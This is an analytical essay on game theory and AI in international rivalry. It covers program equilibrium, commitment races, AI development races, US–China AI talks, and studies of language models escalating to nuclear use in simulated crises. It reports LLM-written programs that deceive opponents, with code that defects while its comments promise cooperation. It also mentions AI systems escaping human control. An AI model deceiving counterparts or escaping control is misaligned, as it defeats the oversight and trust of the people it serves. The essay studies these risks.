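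New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear issues. The chicken example gives some support for this view. If both states think an automated threat has more than a 1 percent chance of causing disaster, neither wants to be the only one with it, so a promise not to build one is self-enforcing.

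### A program that cooperates with its copy

A machine can also make a conditional promise. Suppose that, in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 5, 0 and 1, each government submits a computer program that will play on its behalf. Each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Both governments submit this one:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

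Both programs cooperate, and each government gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program defects, and A gets at most 1. Neither government can gain by changing its program alone, so this is an equilibrium, even though the game is played only once.

Preston McAfee described this idea in 1984, and J. V. Howard developed it in 1988 by showing how a program can recognize a copy of itself. Moshe Tennenholtz named it program equilibrium in 2004. It differs from Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, in which identical players cooperate because they expect to reason alike. Here B's program reads A's, so a change in A's program causes B's to defect. Ordinary game theory is therefore enough to explain why both governments submit the cooperative program.

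The promise works because it is conditional. A program that always cooperated would get 0 against a defector, and its owner would regret submitting it.

### Near-copies

If A's program contains one extra space, the two programs are no longer identical, so both defect and each government gets 1. Washington and Beijing are unlikely to write the same program independently. They could agree on one beforehand, but a program that recognized cooperative behavior rather than identical wording would be more robust.

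In 2014, Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues studied a program that cooperates if it can prove mathematically that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, even if their code is quite different. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, it can prove the statement. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists, and the programs find it.

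Small changes in a program's logic can have surprising results, however. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell examined a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. This rule sounds more generous, but two copies of the program defect against each other. Each copy would defect if it found a proof that both defect, and by the same theorem, this means that such a proof exists. A government that chose its program because it sounded friendly could therefore get the opposite of what it intended.

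Programs that rely on proofs about each other have little direct use for an AI delegate based on a large language model, because nobody can prove much about how such a model will behave. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that uses simulation instead. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If both sides use this program, each simulation can contain another, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates without simulating, and every program before it in the chain copies that choice. With ε = 0.05, the chain is about 20 programs long on average.

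Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, whereas it would get 3 by cooperating. With these payoffs, full cooperation is the best reply whenever ε is at most one third. But for this to work between governments, each would need a runnable copy of the other's delegate, and the delegate would have to behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game.

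### Which program, and is it the one running?

Conditional programs can sustain many outcomes, some of them very unequal. Suppose B proposes that A's program always cooperate and B's defect half the time, with any deviation leading to permanent defection. A gets 1.5 on average and B gets 4. A still does better by accepting than it would under permanent defection, where it gets 1, so this is also an equilibrium. Tennenholtz showed that programs can support any feasible combination of payoffs in which each player gets at least what it could guarantee for itself. Governments can use such programs to enforce a deal, but they still have to agree on one.

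In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni doesn't assume that AI systems will reach an equilibrium. Two AI delegates might each commit to a program before they know the other's, with one insisting on at least 50 percent of a resource and the other on at least 70 percent. They would fight even if each had an elaborate plan for what to do if the other gave in.

A government could also show its rival one program and run another. Suppose that checks reveal the switch with probability v, and that the rival defects too if they do. Cheating is worth 5(1 − v) + v, or 5 − 4v, while honest cooperation is worth 3, so cheating brings no gain if v is at least 0.5. If the temptation payoff is 9 instead of 5, v must be at least 0.75. Running both programs on hardware that neither side controls would help, and tools for reading an AI model's internal workings might too. But the checks would have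 to cover everything that affects the model's choices, including any hidden instructions, and continue until the model acted.

Letting a rival read its program can put a state at a disadvantage. In the bargaining model of war, suppose A's program accepts any share of at least 0.40. If B reads the program, it will offer A exactly 0.40, although B might have been willing to give 0.60. A shared device could avoid this by checking whether the two programs' demands are compatible without revealing them. Disclosing military software is worse, because the code could reveal weaknesses that the rival can attack.

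To enforce a promise, a program must also control something that matters to the party making it. In the vaccine deal, the producer gains 8 by keeping the doses. It could first deposit money worth 10 in a system that would pay the affected country if the doses didn't arrive. The system would still need reliable information about whether they had arrived, perhaps from an inspector both sides trusted.

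### Races to commit

In the game of chicken, each side wants to be the first to throw out its steering wheel. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) describes how this could lead to commitment races, in which AI systems or the people who control them might hurry to commit to threats before thinking them through. Clifton credits the idea to Daniel Kokotajlo.

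Return to the nuclear example and suppose that both states race to set up an automated threat. With probability s, both commit before either sees what the other has done, and disaster follows. Otherwise each is equally likely to be first, so their gains and losses average out to zero. Racing is therefore worth −100s to each state if both race, while a state that stays out when the other races gets −1. If s is 0.5 percent, the payoffs are:

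| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A races** | 1, −1 | −0.5, −0.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race, and the probability of disaster is 1 in 200. It was 1 in 10,000 when neither state could see the other's choice. Visibility makes disaster 50 times as likely here, even if the machines never malfunction, because it gives each state a reason to make the threat. If s is above 1 percent, the race is itself a game of chicken.

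Clifton gives arguments for and against transparency. A country that monitors its rival closely may detect a doomsday machine while it is being built, but the rival has less reason to build one if nobody can see it. Transparency is probably most useful when it reveals preparations early enough for the other side to object before the commitment becomes final. AI could make this harder if states can write and activate a commitment in seconds. A rule that no commitment takes effect until a fixed time after its announcement would reduce s, but as the example shows, a small s doesn't remove the temptation to race.

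A player can also refuse to observe its rival's choice. DiGiovanni describes an AI that closes its information channel until it can make the commitment it wants. If its rival knows this, the rival gains nothing by rushing to make a high demand, since the AI won't see the demand and so can't be influenced by it. In the nuclear example, closing both channels would restore the safer game in which neither side sees the other's choice. But if only one side knows that a channel is closed, the other may make a threat, expecting its rival to see it and back down.

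### Making failure less harmful

States could try to make clashes less destructive instead of trying to prevent every one. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the safe Pareto improvement in 2021. In one, two parties give their delegates new instructions that leave neither party worse off, however the delegates would have played the original game. The parties don't need to predict how the delegates will play or agree on who should win.

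In the nuclear example, the two governments could each place assets worth 10 in escrow and forfeit them instead of launching. They would also instruct their delegates to keep choosing as if a clash were worth −100. If each delegate automates a threat with probability 1 in 100, as before, the chance of a clash stays at 1 in 10,000, but each government now loses 10 in a clash instead of 100. The average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

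The delegates must be instructed to keep choosing in the same way. If they responded to the true loss of 10, each would automate with probability 1 in 10, and they would clash 1 percent of the time. The average loss would be 0.1, ten times what it was before the reform. Each government is tempted to make its own delegate bolder in this way, so the new instructions should take effect only if the other side adopts them too, and both sides must be able to check them.

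Clifton discusses a similar proposal, taken from Powell, to replace a war with a simulation of it. Suppose that A would win a territory worth 1 with probability 0.6, and that fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. War then has an expected value of 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B. If both sides trusted a simulator that gave A the same 60 percent chance, they could let it choose the winner and raise those values to 0.6 and 0.4. But the loser of the simulated war would get nothing, and so would prefer a real war. The proposal works only if both sides can bind themselves to the result before they run the simulation.

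In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), Swadesh Sistla and Max Kleiman-Weiner had language models write programs for such games. The programs could read their opponent's code, and the models revised them over repeated games. Some programs were cooperative, some maximized their own payoff, and some were deceptive. This shows that models can take part in program games, but also that inspection has to examine what a program does, since code can defect even if a comment in it promises cooperation.

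### Why the same program can help or harm

Suppose two governments use the original conditional program in both games. In chicken, it chooses restraint if the other program is a copy and automates a threat otherwise. Two copies therefore choose restraint, and a government that submits any other program gets at most −1. This makes mutual restraint an equilibrium, which it isn't in ordinary chicken.

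Suppose a trivial error keeps the two texts from matching with probability m. In the prisoner's dilemma, the average payoff is then 3 − 2m, which for any m is at least as good as the 1 that each side would get without programs. In chicken, the average payoff is −100m. Each state gets −0.01 when both choose without seeing the other's choice, so the programs do better only if m is below 1 in 10,000.

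The difference comes from what happens when the condition fails. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs defect, which both governments would have done anyway, but in chicken they carry out a threat that both governments would want to cancel. A conditional promise is therefore safe to automate if its punishment only returns the parties to where they would have been without the promise, but as dangerous as a doomsday machine if the punishment is a disaster.

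An official who can overrule a program can use that power to cheat, so an override makes a promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma less reliable. In a nuclear crisis, however, an override lets someone like Petrov stop a mistaken launch. States can keep people in charge of their weapons and still automate promises about money, data or vaccines.

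## AI development as a risk shared by rivals

An AI system that escaped human control, or helped someone make a biological weapon, could harm every state, including those that had no part in building it. One state's caution with AI therefore protects the others, much as cutting its emissions does. But a state that takes more risk with AI may get ahead of its rivals. Racing means developing a technology as fast as possible, and pacing means developing it only as fast as safety work can keep up.

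### Cutting corners to finish first

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models a race to build AI in which each team decides only once how careful to be. More care makes a team's AI safer but slows the team down. The first team to finish wins, and a disaster harms everyone.

Suppose two teams each have a skill level between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. The team with the higher skill minus care wins, and the probability that its AI is safe equals its care. Each team thinks losing is as bad as disaster. If neither team knows any skill levels, even its own, both choose care of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If both teams know both levels, the stronger team can take only as much care as its lead in skill. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster rises to 67 percent.

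More information can also reduce the danger. A team that learns it is ahead by 0.8 can take a lot of care and still win, while a team ahead by 0.1 can take almost none. In this example, knowing the skill levels makes the race safer when the lead is above 0.5, which happens one time in four. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines the same two effects in a model where a lead improves a team's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. In that model, information is more likely to be harmful if a small lead strongly affects who wins.

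### Two developers and a safety threshold

Real developers can respond to each other over time, and *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this with two firms. Each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

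There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk λ may grow with the distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm with capability A, facing a rival with capability B, earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. Its profits therefore rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's, but both firms gain if they advance together.

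Let α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, and let λ be the same at any distance above the threshold. If both firms start at the threshold and race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β = 1. If both pace, their profits grow at half that rate, but there is no risk. With a discount rate r of 3, racing forever is worth 1/(2 + λ) times a firm's current profit, and pacing forever is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4 times current profit. Both firms prefer racing if λ is below 0.5.

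A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival is behind but will race whatever happens. By pacing at the threshold, the leader removes the risk until the rival catches up. Pacing slows the leader's capability growth by 0.5, which reduces its profit growth by 2 × 0.5 = 1, so pacing is worthwhile only if λ is above 1. In general, the first cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β) and the second is (1 − g)α.

| Risk λ | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium |
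|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.40 | Only racing |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Only pacing |

No threat can sustain permanent pacing when λ is below 0.5, because a firm that races gets at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does.

The model has no fixed unit of time. If the unit is a decade, racing makes profits grow by about 10 percent a year instead of 5, and the cutoffs correspond to annual disaster risks of about 5 and 10 percent. Firms that care only about profit would therefore race despite a 4 percent chance of disaster every year. If capability raised profits ten times as fast, both cutoffs would be ten times as high.

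### Why one side's slowdown can fail

Between the two cutoffs, each firm wants to pace if the other will too. Suppose λ is 0.75 and one firm is at the safety threshold with a lead of 0.1. Its options, as multiples of its current profit, are:

| Leader's plan | Rival's behavior after catching up | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Race immediately | Never catches up | 0.364 |
| Pace | Paces too | 0.370 |
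| Pace until the rival catches up, then race | Keeps racing | 0.350 |

If the leader slows down and the rival keeps racing, the leader gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety. It should slow down only if it expects the rival to do the same after drawing level. Slowing down alone is even less useful when the two firms start level, because the rival moves above the threshold anyway. The risk is then the same, and the cautious firm falls behind.

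With these numbers, a leader more than about 0.13 ahead would rather race forever than let its rival catch up. Two level firms that start late, when they are already above the threshold, would have to pause until safety work caught up. Both would accept a pause of up to 0.085, or about ten months if the unit of time is a decade, but would rather keep racing than pause for longer.

### Patience, safety work and hidden models

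The cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 don't depend on the discount rate, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma more patience makes cooperation easier. Patience matters here only if the risk grows as the firms move further above the threshold, because the greatest danger then comes late in the race. Suppose the risk λ starts at zero and rises by 6.4 for each unit of distance above the threshold. With a discount rate of 3, racing is as unattractive as it would be under a constant risk of 0.9, so both outcomes are possible. If the firms are more patient, with a discount rate of 1.5, the equivalent constant risk is 1.26 and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium.

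Firms give up less by pacing when safety work is faster. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a risk of 0.75 is enough to rule out racing. But where risk grows steadily with distance above the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety work advances almost as fast as the firms can. Racing firms then move above the threshold so slowly that they face little danger for a long time.

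Firms also have internal models that their rivals can't see. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a delay L between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it. The rival first observes the capability at deployment. A firm that secretly races during this delay gains a lead of (1 − g)L, which it keeps even if the rival then races too. When λ is 0.75, pacing is an equilibrium only if L is at most 0.27, or about two years and eight months on the decade scale. When λ is 0.6, the limit is under a year. Above the higher cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium with any delay, but racing also becomes an equilibrium again.

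Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators, such as METR, track their internal progress. Their model assumes that a hidden system poses no danger until its owner deploys it. This seems optimistic, since an internal system could escape or speed up the development of more dangerous ones.

In the 2016 model, information is usually harmful because a team that learns the race is close can only cut its own precautions. In this model, observation helps because a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the rival knows this in advance. An agreement between states would therefore benefit more from continuous monitoring than from a single disclosure of who is ahead.

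### From firms to the United States and China

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but states may have different goals than firms do. If each state cares about relative gains and subtracts half of its rival's payoff from its own, joint racing and joint pacing both lose half their value, so the lower cutoff stays at 0.5. But a secret lead becomes much more attractive, and when λ is 0.75, the longest delay that still allows pacing falls from 0.27 to 0.05, or about six months on the decade scale. If each state subtracts all of its rival's payoff, being level is worth nothing, the same as a disaster, so the shared danger no longer restrains either state.

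The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington puts λ at 0.4 and Beijing puts it at 0.9, Washington prefers racing to any agreement to pace. Beijing can't make itself safer by slowing down, because Washington's systems would still be above the threshold, so it races too. Pacing is then a weakest-link problem, and the less worried state is the weakest link. The states would also have to agree on where the safety threshold is, which they already know in the model. In the experiments with tipping points, uncertainty about a threshold was enough to destroy cooperation.

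A disaster such as a cyberattack or an epidemic could devastate one state and largely spare the other. If a government thinks that only 60 percent of disasters would ruin its own country, a total risk of 0.75 is a risk of 0.45 to itself. That is below the lower cutoff of 0.5, so the government prefers to race. But a government has more to lose than a firm does. If a disaster would also do damage equal to the value of pacing forever, the lower cutoff is halved to 0.25. This assumption seems more realistic for a catastrophe that kills large numbers of people, so a state that took the danger seriously might be easier to persuade to pace than a profit-maximizing firm.

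### A trust dilemma or a prisoner's dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They start from the assumptions that supporters of a race make: the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and states understand this and act rationally. They then argue that the same assumptions make racing extremely dangerous for three reasons:

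- Rivals might attack the project before it succeeds, since they would see it as a threat to their survival.
- Capabilities would have to improve very quickly to give one state such an advantage, which would leave little time to learn how to control them.
- Whoever controlled the system would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which could end American democracy.

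If these dangers are large enough, each state would rather hold back as long as its rival does too. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each state if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to its rival, which would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. But their text describes a trust dilemma, in which restraint is best only if the rival also holds back, so the 2 and the 0 are probably in the wrong order. With them switched, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 1/9 chance (about 11 percent) that its rival will too.

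They conclude that checks on compliance need not be close to perfect, but another of their examples requires much more trust. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races, and would hold back only if it were at least 90 percent confident that China would do the same. This is still a trust dilemma, but fairly modest doubts are enough to start a race.

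For the race to be a prisoner's dilemma instead, the prize for racing alone must outweigh these dangers. Let x be the combined chance that racing alone leads to war, loss of control or a coup. Let W be what a state gains from winning, compared with mutual restraint, and C what it loses in a catastrophe. It races against a rival that holds back if

(1 − x)W > xC.

If W is 10 and C is 100, a state races when x is below about 9 percent. Katzke and Futerman assume that states seek survival rather than dominance, which in effect sets W to zero. If racing carries any serious danger, a state then does better to hold back when its rival does. But supporters of a race often describe the prize as lasting military superiority, and a government that wanted this would have a W well above zero. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what governments want and how dangerous they think racing is.

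The model of two firms suggests that visibility matters as well:

| Risk | Rival's progress visible at once | Visible only after a long delay |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both prefer to race | Both prefer to race |
| 0.5 to 1 | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 1 | Pacing | Trust dilemma |

In the middle row, both sides always prefer joint pacing to a joint race. If each can see the other's progress, neither gains by breaking away, but if the delay is long enough, both are tempted to race in secret.

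Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that states could detect a rival's superintelligence project, because it would need enormous data centers that they could observe. They also cite Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the inspected state. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easier to inspect than AI in general, because it would be separate from ordinary civilian uses. That separation is doubtful if companies develop their most capable systems as general-purpose products. Satellite images can show a data center but not what is being trained there. Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far less computing power.

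Between 2020 and 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games that simulated such a race, with players in the roles of governments and AI companies. Their paper, *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), reports that good outcomes almost always required coordination between competitors. But even when players had agreed to slow down, trust was difficult and deception was common. In many games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. This evidence consists of the recollections of the people who ran the games, not measured results, and deception could occur in either kind of dilemma.

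### The calls to pace and the talks with China

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for developers to pace the development of the most advanced AI. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies also signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of companies already ahead.

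Amodei and Altman took their case to the UN Security Council on September 23. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Altman said his company, OpenAI, had slowed its development before and would do so again. That is some evidence that a developer can slow down alone, although, judging by the model, it will keep doing so only if its rivals slow down too. Clement Delangue of Hugging Face, a company that shares open AI models, said the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI.

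Trump rejected new limits. Before meeting Xi in Washington the next day, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, standing beside Trump, Xi said that AI should always remain under human control. But according to Roytburg, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had already held a first dialogue in New York that week, where the United States proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

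After the Washington summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a communication channel for incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Bessent later said they also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). But the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026). When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

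Sharing test methods and incident reports could bring the two governments' estimates of the risk closer together, which matters if one is much less worried than the other. But it would do little to reveal a hidden model that was working as intended. A government may also be tempted to keep quiet about an embarrassing incident, as it might about a disease outbreak.

American policy also aims to preserve a lead. According to AsiaOne, Bessent told CNBC that the best defense against dangerous Chinese models was for US companies to stay ahead. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centers abroad. In the model, holding a rival back can make the leader less willing to pace. If the leader in the earlier example faces a rival that can develop at only 80 percent of full speed, waiting for the rival is worth 0.374 and racing is worth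 0.392, so the leader no longer waits.

Amodei proposed to the Security Council that states begin with a narrow agreement every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and only after that a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with alerts instead, but pacing AI development depends more on verification, because a country can't respond to a rival's secret race until it discovers it.

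## How language models behave in simulated crises

A government that discovers a rival's secret AI project must decide how far to escalate, and AI may advise on that decision or make it. Researchers study how AI might behave in such a crisis by having language models play the leaders of rival states. Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran the best-known of these experiments and published it in February 2026 as *AI Arms and Influence*. Its most quoted result is that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 percent of games. The figure is roughly right, but the game's rules probably account for much of it.

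### Payne's tournament

GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself. The two fictional states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more and better nuclear weapons, while the other has a larger army and a leader with a reputation for being unpredictable.

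In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which didn't have to match. Both sides chose at the same time and saw each other's choices only after the turn. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centers. The models saw a description of each action but not the number used to score it: 0 for returning to pre-crisis positions, 100 for all-out conventional war, 450 for a limited tactical nuclear strike and 1,000 for strategic nuclear war.

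The side that chose the higher number gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Otherwise the side ahead at the end won. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

The software also created accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear action, even a warning, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended.

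### Threats, tactical strikes and strategic war

The table shows how often each model reached each level. The last column counts a game if either side reached that level, so its figure for tactical use, 95 percent, is higher than the 64 to 86 percent for individual models.

| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signaling | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
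| Tactical use | 86% | 79% | 64% | 95% |
| Threat of a strategic strike | 64% | 29% | 36% | 76% |
| Strategic war | 0% | 7% | 14% | At most 14% |

The tactical row includes every action numbered 450 or higher. Two of these are threats against cities, with no weapon fired, so actual use may have been somewhat lower.

Strategic war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once, by the fourth turn of a game in which it had been warned of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 never chose it, but the accident rule turned two of its choices into strategic war, a final warning in one game and a series of tactical strikes in another. The critique *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions this rule, which only lets accidents escalate a crisis. A real accident can also prevent an attack, for example if an order doesn't arrive. The same rule could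 turn a nuclear threat into a tactical strike, so some tactical nuclear use may also have been accidental.

Public accounts of the study sometimes blurred these levels. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, then quotes Payne giving the same figure for tactical nuclear use. Both claims appear in the paper. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* puts tactical use at about 75 percent of games, close to the average of the three models' rates.

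Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons. Payne's King's College London essay, *shall we play a game*, gives the same figure for tactical strikes. In Payne's paper, however, the 25 percent figure covers all 268 nuclear-level actions, including warnings, that had an observable response. For tactical strikes and above, the paper gives 18 percent in one place and 4 out of 28, or 14 percent, in another.

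No model chose any of the eight concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was returning to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices.

### The effect of deadlines

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. The table leaves out games in which a model played itself from the wins and losses:

| | Open-ended: wins–losses | Deadline: wins–losses | Open-ended: average action | Deadline: average action |
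|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 | 78 | 200 |

Against other models, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in one of four open-ended games and in all eight games with a deadline. If the type of game made no difference, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time, and a difference in wins as large as the one observed would occur about 6 percent of the time. The evidence is therefore stronger for a change in how far GPT-5.2 escalated than for a change in how often it won.

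It is harder to show that the deadline caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action." In another, they were told that they faced the destruction of their regime and that "all options must be considered." Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the rest of the scenario.

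The best evidence that the deadline itself had an effect comes from a contest over mining rights, in which neither state's survival was at stake. On the last turn of one game, GPT-5.2 was behind and launched a tactical strike after reasoning that there was "no future turn to recover." Game theory gives a reason to expect this, since a player in a known final round has no future cooperation to protect. Running the same scenario many times with and without a deadline would test the effect directly.

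### Restraint and credibility

GPT-5.2's defeats in open-ended games fit the theory of chicken, in which a reputation for restraint invites pressure. It usually signaled restraint and then showed it, which made its signals credible. Its opponents responded to this pattern by applying more pressure, even though GPT-5.2 had the stronger nuclear forces.

When the stakes were low, Claude's signals matched its actions 84 percent of the time. At higher stakes, most of its actions went further than its signals. Opponents could see this record but did not adapt to it.

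Payne also concludes that credible signals can speed up escalation, but the evidence for a general rule is weak because each model played itself only once and the results differed. When Claude played itself, both sides found each other highly credible, and they reached the nuclear level by turn 4 in a game that ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signaling. Two copies of Gemini did not trust each other and took nuclear action on the first turn. Escalation seems to depend more on what players credibly commit to doing than on how credible they are.

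The models made 285 explicit conditional threats, and opponents de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them. Some opponents might have escalated further without the threats, so this figure doesn't show that the threats failed. A fair test would compare similar situations with and without a threat.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted players to consider revealing accidents, but no model told its opponent that an escalation was unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate. An explanation might not have helped much, since a deliberate aggressor would also have reason to call its attack a mistake. Pulling back on the next turn would have been more convincing.

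### A contest that rewards winning

The scoring itself encouraged escalation. In a simplified turn, suppose that each side either restrains itself or escalates, and count only the territory it gains or loses:

| | B restrains itself | B escalates |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **A escalates** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each side does better by escalating whatever the other does, and mutual escalation is no worse than mutual restraint. As in a prisoner's dilemma between states that care only about relative gains, the two sides cannot sustain cooperation however much they value future payoffs. Unlike in chicken, a clash is not the worst outcome for either side. Both sides lost military strength when they fought in the tournament, but a side could still win after a nuclear exchange. These payoffs make the absence of concessions much less surprising.

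Under another rule, a threat against cities had its full effect on territory only after one side had used a tactical nuclear weapon. This gave a side that wanted to make such threats a reason to use one first. In one game, Claude led by almost four points on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won outright, a swing of about nine points. A real army could hardly lose that much ground so quickly because of a threat.

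The models didn't see the scoring numbers, but they saw how the balance of territory changed. The wording of the scenarios mattered too. In the games about a shift in power, Claude justified acting early by citing an instruction that the opportunity might not come again. Those games are therefore weak evidence that models look for preventive wars on their own.

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in which two nuclear-armed states had a border dispute, and AI players chose their own goals and wrote their own moves. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. They also avoided war when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side was told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

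League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they don't claim to have found the cause. Their players also wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying both the goals and the way players make moves.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. Language models learn from published writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while private doubts rarely reach the training data.

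The tournament suggests that both the rules and the model affect how far a player escalates. In the same scenario about protecting an alliance, Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities, while two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signaling. The scoring therefore did not force every player to escalate. But GPT-5.2 escalated much more in other scenarios, so its restraint was not a fixed trait.

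### Earlier games and human players

Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) describes the first major experiment on language models in simulated crises, by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that eight copies of a model each ran a country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested escalated, sometimes suddenly, and a version of GPT-4 without training on human feedback escalated most. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) adds that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that nuclear attacks were rare.

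These results can't show whether models are more aggressive than people. Max Lamparth and colleagues tested this in 2024 by giving the same US–China crisis over Taiwan to language models and national security experts. Payne describes the models in that study as significantly more aggressive than the experts, while *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) quotes the milder finding that they "can be more aggressive." Changes to the scenario strongly affected the models' choices. Lamparth's game had no nuclear options, so it doesn't provide a human baseline for Payne's results.

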